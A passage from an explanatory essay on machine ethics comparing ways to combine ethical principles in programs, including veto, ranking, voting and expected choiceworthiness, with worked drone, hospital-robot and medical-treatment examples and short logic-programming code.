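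| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the heavy man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing on the footbridge | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Intercept the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Carry on to the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable by EachForOne, unacceptable by OneForEach |

Neither criterion captures proportionality well. Carrying on fails OneForEach only because it has benefits besides the factory's safety. If that were the only benefit on the list, it would pass. An action can also pass OneForEach despite a grave harm. Bonnemains and colleagues add the harm of becoming a murderer to the footbridge case and suppose that it is out of proportion to saving five lives. Pushing still passes, because the man's death is in proportion to the rescue and one such harm is enough.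 Pushing fails EachForOne, as one would expect, but that criterion is applied to each harm separately. The safety of a single factory could therefore excuse harm to civilians in any number of places, as long as each harm was proportionate on its own.

The choice of criterion affects the utilitarian framework too. Suppose the agent cares more about not becoming a murderer than about the five lives. Under EachForOne, the good effects of pushing still outweigh the bad, because the five lives matter more than the heavy man's. Under OneForEach they don't, because the five lives would also have to matter more than the agent's innocence. Choosing a criterion is therefore a moral choice, and a designer who treats it as a technical detail will make it without noticing.

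Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one framework is not enough to compute an ethical decision. The deontological framework can't distinguish between the drone's options, the utilitarian one may be unable to compare them, and double effect forbids a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life, though they think people might well expect it to. They recommend using several frameworks to get the widest possible view of a situation. If a machine shares authority with a human operator, it could present each decision with arguments for and against it from frameworks the operator might not have considered. A table of verdicts is enough for this. They mention voting systems, game theory and methods for decisions with several criteria as possible ways to compare the frameworks' judgments in later work.

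Even a single drone would need such a method. Under a veto rule, a decision is forbidden if any framework forbids it. Both decisions in the footbridge case are then forbidden. So are both of the drone's, because the utilitarian framework forbids carrying on and double effect forbids the interception. If people aren't ranked above goods, the rule must also specify how to treat a verdict of "undetermined". If that verdict counts as a veto, both of the drone's options are again forbidden. If it doesn't, and the program uses EachForOne, the only permissible decision is to fly on and let the missile harm the civilians.

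Any of these rules would take a line or two of ASP, and each works whether the theory of the good is open or fixed, so an open theory of the good does not commit a program to a single principle. The 2017 framework and the drone model both lack a justified rule for combining the verdicts, and settling what is good would not provide one. Even after the designer has ranked people above goods, the utilitarian framework and double effect give different verdicts on whether the drone may shield the civilians, and someone still has to justify following one over the other.

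## What happens when the principles are ranked?

A designer can settle the disagreement about the drone by ranking one principle above the other. If the utilitarian framework comes first and people rank above goods, the drone shields the civilians. If double effect comes first, with the EachForOne criterion, the drone flies on to the launcher. Cointe and colleagues build such a preference order into their model, and it may leave some pairs of principles unranked. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a 2016 system with a similar "ethical policy", which puts all of an agent's principles in a single order.

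### From beliefs to a judgment

An agent in Cointe and colleagues' model goes through four processes. In the first, it forms beliefs about the situation and desires about what to do or bring about. In the second, it works out which actions are possible and which it desires, either for themselves or for their effects.

The third process uses the user's moral values and moral rules to identify the moral actions. The rules can use finer labels than "good" and "bad". For example, under one rule, honesty towards a liar is "quite good".

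In the fourth process, the agent applies every ethical principle to every action, taking into account whether the action is possible, desired and moral. It then uses its preference order to select an action from the resulting table of verdicts.

Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Constant's murderer. A fugitive is hiding in a man's house. The pursuer, who wants to kill the fugitive, asks the host where he is and threatens to kill the host too if he does not cooperate. The host's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble with the pursuer. He knows three principles:

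- Motive: do what is possible if at least one moral rule or desire supports it.
- Prohibition: avoid whatever at least one moral rule forbids.
- Double effect: do only what satisfies the usual conditions.

| Action | Double effect | Prohibition | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The host ranks the principles in the order of the columns, with double effect first. Lying fails double effect and drops out, but the other two actions pass. Cointe and colleagues break such ties with a lexicographic rule, which works like alphabetical order. If two actions get the same verdict under the first principle, the host compares them by the second, just as one compares the second letters of words that share a first letter. Refusing to answer passes the second principle, the prohibition, and telling the truth does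 not, so the host refuses.

This case shows how the tie-break works but does not test the ranking. Refusing satisfies all three principles, so the host would refuse under any order, and also under the veto rule. Even if the host could not refuse, the ranking would make no difference. Telling the truth passes every principle that lying passes, and also double effect, which lying fails, so the host would betray the fugitive under any order. The paper states the verdicts of double effect without deriving them. Presumably lying fails because it is bad in itself, and telling the truth passes because it saves the host's own life.

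### Robin Hood's six principles

The ranking does matter in the program about Robin Hood. He believes that Paul is the only poor person, and he wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. His moral rules favour generosity to the poor. The program's verdicts on his eleven possible actions fall into three groups:

| Action | perfAct | dutNR | desNR | dutFst | nR | desFst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
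| Give to Paul | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, or court Marian | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any of the other seven | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The paper gives a definition for only one principle, `perfAct`, which an action satisfies if it is possible, desired and moral. The other names seem to stand for versions of "duty first", "desire first" and "no regret". Robin Hood ranks the principles from left to right. No action satisfies the first principle, because he does not desire to give to Paul and nothing he desires is generous. Only giving to Paul satisfies the second, so the program selects that action.

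With the agent's name left out and some predicates renamed, the rules that make the selection are:

```
exists_better(P1,X) :- satisfies(P1,X), prefers(P2,P1), satisfies(P2,Y).
selected(P1,X) :- satisfies(P1,X), not exists_better(P1,X).
```

`Y` in the first rule can be any action, so an action that satisfies principle `P1` drops out if any action satisfies a higher principle. In effect, the solver goes down the ranking to the first principle that some action satisfies, keeps every action that satisfies it, and ignores the principles below. Robin Hood would still give to Paul if every verdict in the last four columns of the table were reversed.

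These rules contain no tie-break. In the fugitive's case they would select both telling the truth and refusing, as Cointe and colleagues point out. A programmer can add the lexicographic rule in a few lines, written here in the notation used for the eight principles of Berreby and colleagues:

```
settled(P,X,Y) :- prefers(Q,P), permissible(Q,X), action(Y), not permissible(Q,Y).
settled(P,X,Y) :- prefers(Q,P), permissible(Q,Y), action(X), not permissible(Q,X).
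beats(X,Y) :- permissible(P,X), action(Y), not permissible(P,Y), not settled(P,X,Y).
beaten(Y) :- beats(X,Y).
permissible(Y) :- action(Y), not beaten(Y).
```

The first two lines check whether a principle above `P` already distinguishes the two actions. If none does, and `P` permits X but not Y, then X beats Y. An action is permissible overall if nothing beats it. Lower principles can now affect the result, but only when every higher one gives both actions the same verdict. Actions can still tie. If giving to Paul were not an option, the two thefts and the courtship would all be permissible, because their verdicts are the same in every column.

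With or without the tie-break, a single principle decides between any two actions. The deciding principle may change with the situation, but the others have no influence on the choice. Cointe and colleagues saw a similar limitation in other logic-based programs.

Robin Hood judges other people by the same rules. When Little John gives something to Peter, Robin Hood checks whether he would have selected that action himself. He would have selected only giving to Paul, so he judges Little John unethical. By this test, Little John would be unethical even if he had done nothing, because the program has no category for conduct that is acceptable but not the best available. The two agree about what is right and differ only in their beliefs about who is poor. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and the verdict changes when Robin Hood uses those beliefs.

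### Ranking the doctor's principles

In the medical example with helpfulness as the good, four of the eight principles give all three treatments the same verdict, so they don't affect the lexicographic rule's result, wherever they are ranked.

Of the other four principles, least bad consequence permits only Alpha, double effect only Beta, and act utilitarianism only Gamma. If one of these three ranks first, it decides the case. The benefits-versus-costs principle permits both Beta and Gamma, so if it ranks first, the choice depends on whether double effect or act utilitarianism ranks higher. Of the 24 possible orders of these four principles, 6 select Alpha, 9 select Beta and 9 select Gamma. Unlike the veto rule, ranking always gives the doctor an answer, but the doctor can get any of the three treatments by choosing the order.

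If the good is respect for the right to life, as in the 2017 version, every ranking selects Alpha. Least bad consequence and act utilitarianism permit only Alpha, and the principles that permit another treatment do not forbid Alpha. How much the ranking matters therefore depends on the theory of the good.

Under a ranking, giving deaths more weight can lead to a choice that kills more people. Suppose that helpfulness is the good again and that the doctor ranks double effect first and act utilitarianism second. If a death counts as much as one cure, double effect permits Beta, so the doctor gives Beta and 25 patients die. If a death counts as much as two cures, double effect forbids every treatment, so the program moves on to act utilitarianism. That principle selects Gamma, which double effect had ruled out for using deaths as a means, and 30 patients die.

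This happens because the only verdicts are "permissible" and "impermissible". When a principle forbids every option, the program has no information about which option violates it least. For the same reason, a ban on killing at the top of the ranking would not affect the doctor's choice, even though one treatment kills 20 patients and another kills 30.

### Principles of equal rank

This problem does not arise if each principle instead ranks the options from best to worst and permits those at the top, as in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019). A single principle then always permits something. For example, a ban on killing could rank the treatments by number of deaths and permit Alpha. Double effect would be harder to write as a ranking, because someone would have to decide whether a disproportionate harm is worse than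 a harm used as a means.

Baum and colleagues also allow several principles to share a rank. Each principle applies only when its condition holds. The program finds the highest rank with at least one principle that applies, and keeps the options that all the applicable principles of that rank permit. Lower ranks do not break ties. If several options remain, the machine chooses the one that best serves its ordinary goals, and picks at random if there is still a tie.

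If double effect and benefits versus costs shared the top rank in the medical example, the doctor would have to give Beta, the only treatment that both permit. If double effect shared the top rank with act utilitarianism instead, no treatment would remain. Baum and colleagues call such a case a true moral dilemma and do not say what a machine should do in one. They note that if a machine must never stop working, the principles sharing a rank must always leave it at least one option. This would be hard to guarantee in advance, because whether two principles conflict depends on the situation.

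In a footnote they mention a more permissive alternative, keeping every option that at least one of the top principles permits. The doctor could then choose between Beta and Gamma. Cointe and colleagues' printed rules already work this way when the preference order ranks neither of two principles above the other, so the solver selects the actions that satisfy either one.

### One theory first and another for ties

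In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues combine deontology and utilitarianism by ranking one above the other. They use the higher-ranked theory to order the possible outcomes and the other to break ties. The user chooses which theory ranks higher.

Their first example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One can end the life of a patient on life support, which would provide organs for several other people. The other can delay expensive medication for a patient in extreme pain, which would save the hospital money. With deontology as the main theory, the outcomes come out as follows:

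| Outcome | Deontological order | Average utility | Combined order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots do neither | Best | 0 | 1 |
| One robot delays the medication | Tied in the middle | 1 | 2 |
| One robot ends the patient's life | Tied in the middle | 0.5 | 3 |
| The robots do both | Worst | 1.5 | 4 |

The robots should therefore do neither. Utility affects only the order of the two middle outcomes, and only because the deontological order ranks killing one patient as no worse than delaying another's pain relief, a tie few deontologists would accept. If utilitarianism is the main theory, the robots should do both.

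The paper's formal definition does not produce the combined order. It makes one outcome at least as good as another if it is at least as good under at least one of the two theories. Doing neither is then at least as good as doing both, because it ranks higher under deontology. Doing both is also at least as good as doing neither, because it has more utility, so the two outcomes are equal. The same happens with every other pair in the table, so the definition ranks all four outcomes equally and gives the robots no reason to spare the patient. To get the order that Baniasadi and colleagues describe, a programmer has to use the tie-break from their explanation instead of the definition.

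### Where could a ranking come from?

Cointe and colleagues include Robin Hood's preference order in their description of him, and offer no argument for putting his duties above his desires. The user supplies the ranking, as well as the theory of the good. This is acceptable for representing a particular person's ethics, but less satisfactory for a hospital that wants to know which ranking its machines should use.

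The hospital could ask the people affected to rank the principles. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, doubt that asking stakeholders about their values is enough to guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct, since some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. A survey might show that most patients put double effect above act utilitarianism, but it would not show that they are right. A court or another public authority could set the ranking instead, as Wright proposed for conflicts between legal rules. That would give the ranking legitimacy, but it would not show that the ranking is correct either.

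One could also derive the ranking from the principles themselves. Constant's theory does this by letting the more specific principle prevail over the more general one. This works for a rule about lying and an exception for murderers, but it can't rank double effect and act utilitarianism, because both apply to every action. Another option is to rank principles by how good the results are when people follow them. This would in effect put a consequentialist principle above all the others, so a deontologist would reject the method.

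Baum and colleagues argue for one particular priority, using the example of a hospital robot that has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it but could not then get back to its charging station. Other patients will probably need resuscitation later. Charging first may save more lives, but Baum and colleagues think the robot should help the patient who is there, partly because people would not trust a machine that left. This point about trust is an appeal to consequences, so a utilitarian could accept it, add the loss of trust to the calculation and still ask whether it outweighs any additional deaths from not charging first.

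### Small breaches and great harms

Even a well-founded ranking has a drawback, because under strict priority no amount of good done under a lower principle can make up for a breach of a higher one. If honesty ranks above loyalty and a murderer at the door asks whether a friend is inside, the agent must betray the friend rather than tell a one-word lie.

Baniasadi and colleagues' second example has the same difficulty. A robot is about to give an elderly woman her medicine when the fire alarm goes off, though there is no other sign of a fire. Delaying the medicine might lead to a heart attack, but if the alarm is real, everyone in the house might die. The deontological order puts the medicine first, so a robot with deontology as its main theory gives her the medicine and then deals with the alarm. Increasing the utility of calling the fire brigade would not change that order. Even if smoke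 filled the room, the robot would still give the medicine first until someone revised the order.

One reply is that the fault lies in a badly written principle, not in the ranking. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, discuss a rule that bans vehicles from a park to protect people on foot. They think an ambulance should clearly be allowed in to collect an injured person. A programmer can write this exception into the rule, as with the starving orphan, and leave the rule at the top of the ranking. But this works only for exceptions that someone has foreseen. Szabo and Modgil also consider a rescue robot that follows Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to allow one to come to harm. Taken literally, the law could make the robot stop a bystander who is cutting into a victim's throat to open an airway. In Asimov's stories this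 law takes priority over the other two, so neither of them could correct the mistake.

### Changing the order with the context

A programmer who can't foresee every exception could change the ranking when circumstances call for it. Two-level utilitarianism is a theory of this kind. People normally follow moral rules, but in novel situations where the rules fail them, they work out the consequences directly. A program could express this with two lines:

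```
prefers(rules,consequences) :- not novel.
prefers(consequences,rules) :- novel.
```

The difficult part is defining `novel`. Because `not` is negation as failure, the rules keep the highest priority whenever the program cannot derive that a situation is new.

Other circumstances count against calculating consequences. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. With little time and computing power, the robot predicts that the blockade will last and concludes that saving the insulin would save more lives. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. The robot's duty to help people in immediate danger does not depend on such a forecast, so Szabo and Modgil argue that this duty should take precedence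 here, even if most people prefer utilitarianism in general. Their own model reduces the weight of the less reliable theory instead of reordering a ranking.

These two reasons for changing the order can conflict. A situation may be both new, which favours working out the consequences, and urgent, which favours following the rules. The program then needs a further ranking to decide which feature of the context matters more.

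Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), propose a general way to make a program sensitive to context. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night", and a list of changes that the program makes when the condition holds. In one example, a smart home switches off a light if the total utility of doing so is positive. Saving electricity always counts as 1, while poor visibility counts as −10 in the evening and 0 at night. The total is −9 in the evening, so the light stays on, and 1 at night, so it goes off.

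The context changes the utilities, goals and facts that a principle uses, but not the principle itself, so the home applies utilitarianism at all hours. Switching to another theory would take an additional step. Dennis and colleagues require that contexts which can occur together never assign different utilities to the same thing, so the programmer has to resolve conflicts between contexts beforehand. The benefit is that a verification program can check that the system respects certain key values in every context.

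### Letting lower principles outweigh higher ones

Baum and colleagues consider a more radical reply, giving up strict priority, when they turn to uncertainty. Patients call the hospital robot without telling it what they need, because otherwise they might exaggerate to get help sooner, so the robot has to rely on probabilities. For each case that might be true, it multiplies the probability by the "relevance" of every principle that would then apply. It adds up the results for each option, including the option's expected utility for the robot's ordinary goals, and chooses the option with the highest total.

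Suppose a patient calls a robot, and there is a 5% chance that he needs resuscitation and a 95% chance that he wants a glass of water. The robot's battery is too low for it to fetch water and return to its charging station. A higher principle requires the robot to answer urgent calls, and a lower one requires it to charge in cases like the glass of water. If the higher principle has a relevance of 10 and the lower one a relevance of 1, multiplying relevance by probability gives answering a score of 0.5 and charging a score of 0.95. The robot then goes to charge, unless expected utility changes the result. If the higher principle has a relevance of 20 instead, answering scores 1 and the robot goes to the patient.

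The ranking requires only that the higher principle have the greater relevance, so both 10 and 20 are allowed. Baum and colleagues let the designer decide whether enough lower principles can together outweigh a higher one. If they can't, the higher principle needs something like infinite relevance. The robot would then have to answer every call that had any chance of being urgent, and it might never recharge for a less important reason.

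With finite numbers, nobody can guarantee that the robot will attempt a rescue however small the chance of success. Baum and colleagues accept this for many machines, since the robot could still explain its choice by the reasons it weighed. They think the public needs firmer guarantees for autonomous weapons and trading systems. They therefore want moral principles to be able to override these machines' other goals absolutely, even if a machine sometimes has to stop because it has no permissible option left.

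## Can the verdicts be counted or averaged?

If several minor principles can together outweigh a major one, as Baum and colleagues allow for the hospital robot, someone has to decide how much each principle weighs. The simplest choice is to give every principle one vote and pick the action that the most principles permit. This takes three lines:

```
votes(A,N) :- action(A), N = #count{ P : permissible(P,A) }.
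outvoted(A) :- votes(A,N), votes(B,M), M > N.
permissible(A) :- action(A), not outvoted(A).
```

The expression `#count` returns the number of principles `P` that permit the action. In the medical example with helpfulness as the good, three of the eight principles permit Alpha, four permit Beta and four permit Gamma, so the program permits both Beta and Gamma.

Only two principles treat Beta and Gamma differently. Without act utilitarianism, Beta leads by four votes to three, and without double effect, Gamma leads by the same margin. The result therefore depends on which principles were chosen. Berreby and colleagues chose five consequentialist principles and three with deontological elements to illustrate what their framework can express. They don't suggest that five to three is a fair balance between the two traditions.

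The eight votes are also not independent. Benefits versus costs, act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism and the proportionality test in double effect all add up the same weights, so changing one weight can change several votes. If a death counts as two cures instead of one, Beta loses the votes of benefits versus costs, rule utilitarianism and double effect. Alpha's count falls from 3 to 2, Beta's from 4 to 1 and Gamma's from 4 to 2. Three of Beta's four votes therefore depended on the same assumption about how much a death weighs, which a doctor who took the four votes for broad agreement would have overlooked.

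Some votes follow logically from others. Double effect is more demanding than benefits versus costs, which is more demanding than the ban on purely harmful actions, so an action that gets a vote from double effect also gets votes from the other two. Near-duplicate principles cause a similar problem. If the 2018 version of least bad consequence that compares total harm were counted separately alongside the other eight principles, Alpha would gain a vote and all three treatments would tie at four.

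An election gives people equal votes because they have an equal claim to be heard, but principles have no such claim. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a book about how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is correct, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) observe that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory.

### Is Arrow's theorem the obstacle?

A well-known theorem seems to threaten any attempt to combine principles by voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951. It concerns two or more voters who each rank at least three options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and a rule that turns their rankings into one overall ranking. The overall ranking must be transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Arrow proved that no rule meets all four of these conditions:

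- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking whatever rankings the voters have.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks X above Y, then X is above Y overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on where anyone places a third option.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

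Putting the principles in strict order of priority meets the first three conditions but fails the last. The top principle is a dictator because it determines the order of any two options that it doesn't rank equally.

Majority voting on pairs of options fails the first condition. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager who has to hire one of three applicants and divides his confidence among three moral views. He gives 30% to a view that ranks a single mother first, a well-qualified graduate second and a young man from a poor background third. He gives another 30% to a view that ranks the graduate first, the young man second and the mother third. He gives the remaining 40% to a view that ranks the young man first, the mother second and the graduate third. The mother then beats the graduate by 70 to 30, the graduate beats the young man by 60 to 40, and the young man beats the mother by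 70 to 30. These majorities form a cycle, so they give no overall ranking.

This can't happen if each principle only sorts actions into permissible and impermissible. A principle then favours Beta over Alpha only if it permits Beta and forbids Alpha. Benefits versus costs and double effect both do this, and least bad consequence does the reverse. The other principles give both treatments the same verdict and so add equally to both totals, which means Beta's majority of two to one has the same margin as its lead of four permissions to three. For any pair of actions, pairwise majority therefore always agrees with the count of permissions, and a ranking by count can't be circular.

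Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out counting verdicts. A list of two-way verdicts can't express every ranking of three options, so the condition of unrestricted domain doesn't hold. Within the narrower domain, counting meets the other three conditions. The theorem would apply if each principle ranked all the options, as Baum and colleagues propose.

Irrelevant options can still affect the result, because some principles compare each action with its alternatives. Suppose the hospital runs out of Alpha, which was in last place. Beta's worst consequence is now the least bad, so the principle that compares worst consequences changes its verdict to favor Beta. Under the same counting rule, Beta now leads Gamma by five to four.

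### From votes to expected values

One way to improve on equal votes is to weight each principle by its credence, which is how likely we think it is to be correct. MacAskill and colleagues use the name "My Favorite Option" for choosing the option most likely to be permissible. With a credence of one eighth in each of the eight principles, this gives the same result as counting, since Beta and Gamma each have a 50% chance of being permissible. But credences handle near-duplicates better than counting does, because if a principle is split into two versions, they share its credence and add no extra weight.

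My Favorite Option still leaves out how wrong an action would be. Susan, for example, is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally, and she has three options. The first is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. My Favorite Option rules out the third because it has no chance of being permissible. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan should choose it, since each of the others has an even chance of being extremely wrong.

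Their own rule takes this into account. Each theory gives every option a score for its choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The agent then chooses the option with the highest average:

```
expected choiceworthiness of an option =
    sum over the theories of (credence in the theory x its score for the option)
```

This is how decision theory usually handles uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment. They imagine someone who is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which it was before deciding what to eat.

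The rule treats moral theories as rivals about which the agent may be mistaken. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) starts instead from the view that principles conflict because morality itself is complex, not because people don't know which theory is true. On that view, several principles can be correct at once, and a credence is the wrong kind of number for combining them. A doctor may be certain that how many patients are cured and how they are cured both matter, without knowing how much each matters. The same formula would work if each principle were weighted by its importance instead of the agent's credence in it.

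### The price of a violation

Suppose the doctor has a credence of one half in act utilitarianism and one half in double effect. Act utilitarianism provides scores for the treatments, namely their totals. Double effect provides only verdicts, so the programmer has to turn them into scores. Let a permissible treatment score 0 and a violation score −k:

| Treatment | Act utilitarianism | Double effect | Expected choiceworthiness |
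|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −5 | −k | −2.5 − k/2 |
| Beta | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Gamma | +20 | −k | 10 − k/2 |

Beta beats Gamma if 2.5 is greater than 10 − k/2, that is, if k is greater than 15. If k is 10, the doctor should give Gamma, and if k is 20, Beta. Neither theory provides a value for k. Act utilitarianism measures benefits and harms but adds no special penalty for using a death as a means. Double effect forbids Gamma but doesn't measure the wrong in cures.

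The doctor's credences can't replace k, because the ranking depends on both. If `p` is the doctor's credence in double effect, Beta ranks above Gamma when k exceeds 15 × (1 − p)/p. That threshold is 45 when `p` is one quarter and 5 when `p` is three quarters.

The programmer also has to decide what to count as one violation. With a fixed penalty of 20 for each decision, the doctor should give Beta to 100 patients. With 200 patients, Gamma's advantage under act utilitarianism doubles from 15 to 30 but the penalty is still 20, so the doctor should give Gamma, even though twice as many deaths now serve as a means. A penalty for each person whose death serves as a means avoids this. There are 30 such deaths per 100 patients, so the doctor should give Beta whenever the penalty exceeds half a cure per death, whatever the size of the group.

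### Is there a common unit?

The difficulty with k is an example of the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, which Derek Parfit called "fatal" to accounts of how to act under moral uncertainty. The problem takes two forms. The first concerns theories that only rank options. On Kant's view, as MacAskill and colleagues read him, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of these two gaps is larger. An average can't include a theory in which the sizes of such gaps can't be compared.

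Other theories do measure how much better one action is than another, but each uses its own scale. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't affect comparisons within the theory, just as switching from metres to centimetres doesn't change which of two roads is longer or by what factor. But it gives the theory ten times as much influence when its scores are averaged with another theory's.

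A case on which two theories agree may not give them a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues show this for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so one could set the value of saving one such person equal in both. But the exchange rate would then depend on which person one chose. Suppose a drug gives people nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life by the square root of its length. For someone aged 16, the utilitarian gain is 25 − 16 = 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. For someone aged 64, the utilitarian gain is again 9, but the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

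MacAskill and colleagues hold that many theories can still be compared. For those that can't, they turn to voting theory. They recommend the Borda rule when theories only rank the options, and this rule doesn't require anyone to choose k. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. These scores are then averaged, with each theory weighted by the agent's credence in it. Under act utilitarianism, Gamma scores 2, Beta 0 and Alpha −2. Under double effect, Beta ranks above the other two, which are tied, so Beta scores 2 and the others −1 each. With equal credences, the averages are +1 for Beta, +0.5 for Gamma and −1.5 for Alpha, so the doctor gives Beta.

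For theories that measure distances without sharing a unit, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and the worst available option as equal in every theory. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. They argue that this gives each theory an equal say, because a theory that gives all options the same score has no influence, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures how far a theory is from that. Either method determines k in the medical example:

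| Method | Implied k | Beta wins if the credence in double effect exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 25 | 37.5% |
| Borda rule | None needed | 40% |
| Equal variances | About 21.8 | About 41% |

The three methods agree closely here, but adding an option can make them disagree. Suppose the cupboard also contains a drug that would kill all 100 patients. No one would consider giving it, but it scores −100 under act utilitarianism, which widens the range of that theory's scores. With equal ranges, k rises from 25 to 120, and Beta now wins if the credence in double effect exceeds 11%. With equal variances the threshold falls to 12%, but under the Borda rule it falls only to 33%. Without the poison, a doctor with a credence of 20% in double effect would give Gamma under all three methods. With it, the doctor would switch to Beta under the two methods that rescale the theories, but not under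 the Borda rule.

The Borda rule has a similar weakness because it violates Arrow's independence condition. In the hiring case it selects the young man, but if the single mother withdraws, it selects the graduate, although each theory still ranks those two as before. Adding a duplicate option can also change the result. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a trolley case in which the rule recommends flicking the switch if it can go only one way, but doing nothing if it can go either left or right. They solve this by giving each option a share of the space of possibilities, so that the two ways of flicking the switch split one share. This removes the effect of duplicates, but a lethal drug doesn't duplicate any existing option.

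MacAskill and colleagues defend their methods as procedures for reaching a decision, not claims about how the theories really compare. If there is no fact about how bad a violation of double effect is, measured in cures, then no fact is misreported when k changes with the options. Using all conceivable options instead of the available ones would keep k stable, but nobody could work out the scores. They therefore prefer to use only the available options, though they say they are not confident about this. Their reply is reasonable as a defence of fairness between theories, but it does not explain to a patient's family why an unused drug should affect which treatment the patient gets.

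### Absolute prohibitions

Many deontologists would reject any finite k, because they think no benefit can outweigh doing something forbidden. If k is infinite, the average rules out Gamma for a doctor with any credence in double effect, even one in a million. If the code of conduct is also treated as absolute, the method can't choose between the three treatments, because the code forbids them all and each would score minus infinity.

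Lockhart's method avoids infinite scores but can still give an absolute ban too much power. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a murderer at her door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act condemns ten billion people to lives of agony, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If both theories' scores have the same range across all possible situations, a lie under the ban is as bad as condemning the ten billion under utilitarianism. Her 1% credence in the ban is then enough to make it wrong to lie to save her family. Equalizing variances instead of ranges reduces this effect. A theory that puts almost every act at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so its scores are scaled down more.

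Christian Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) uses stochastic dominance, which doesn't require a size for the penalty. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of moral quality, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney considers agents who are unsure whether an act would violate a constraint, but the reasoning also fits the doctor. If double effect is correct, Beta is right and Gamma is a serious wrong. If act utilitarianism is correct, Gamma is right and Beta is wrong. Suppose Beta would be the less serious wrong. If the credence in double effect is at least one half, Beta is at least as likely as Gamma to be right, and it carries no risk of the more serious wrong. Beta therefore dominates, whether k is 16 or a million.

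The argument still depends on one comparison between the theories, that violating double effect is worse than giving the second-best treatment. A committed utilitarian might reject this comparison, since choosing Beta over Gamma means 20 fewer cures and only 5 fewer deaths. But it is a much weaker assumption than a numerical exchange rate. Below a credence of one half, neither treatment dominates the other, so the doctor needs another way to decide.

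### Averages in artificial agents

Some recent designs for artificial agents use these methods. In Szabo and Modgil's model, a credence can stand for the share of a population that favours a theory. Their firefighting robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. They assign a reliability of 0.1 to its hurried utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin. In one version of the model, the robot lowers any credence that exceeds the reliability of the theory's assessment to match that reliability, then rescales the credences to add up to 1. For the room with the insulin, this gives 0.2 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for deontology. For the room with the patient, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

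Under utilitarianism, saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. Under deontology, the scores are 0 and 3. The averages are 0.2 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. It would have done so without the adjustment, since the original credences give 0.6 and 1.2. The decision here comes from the assumption that the deontological score is three times the utilitarian one, and Szabo and Modgil leave open how to assign such scores. If the insulin had scored 3 under utilitarianism, the robot would have saved the insulin with the original credences and the patient with the adjusted ones.

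Using different credences for different actions can also violate weak Pareto, meaning that an action can rank lower overall even though it ranks higher under every theory. In Szabo and Modgil's example, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under act utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under two-level utilitarianism. The insulin scores higher under both theories, but with adjusted credences the averages are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and conclude that the violation need not be a fault.

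The reversal, however, depends on where a theory's scale starts. If one subtracts 3 from both two-level scores, they become 1 and 0, and the theory still favours the insulin by the same margin. But the averages are then 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin. If the credences were the same for every action, the shift would change all the averages by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. The adjusted model therefore needs theories that share a zero point, which is a stronger requirement than a shared unit.

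A planner can also average within a theory without averaging across theories. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, each moral consideration has its own measure of worth, and the planner averages the worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. This handles uncertainty about what will happen, such as whether a theft will succeed, but it doesn't provide a way to convert worth under one consideration into worth under another.

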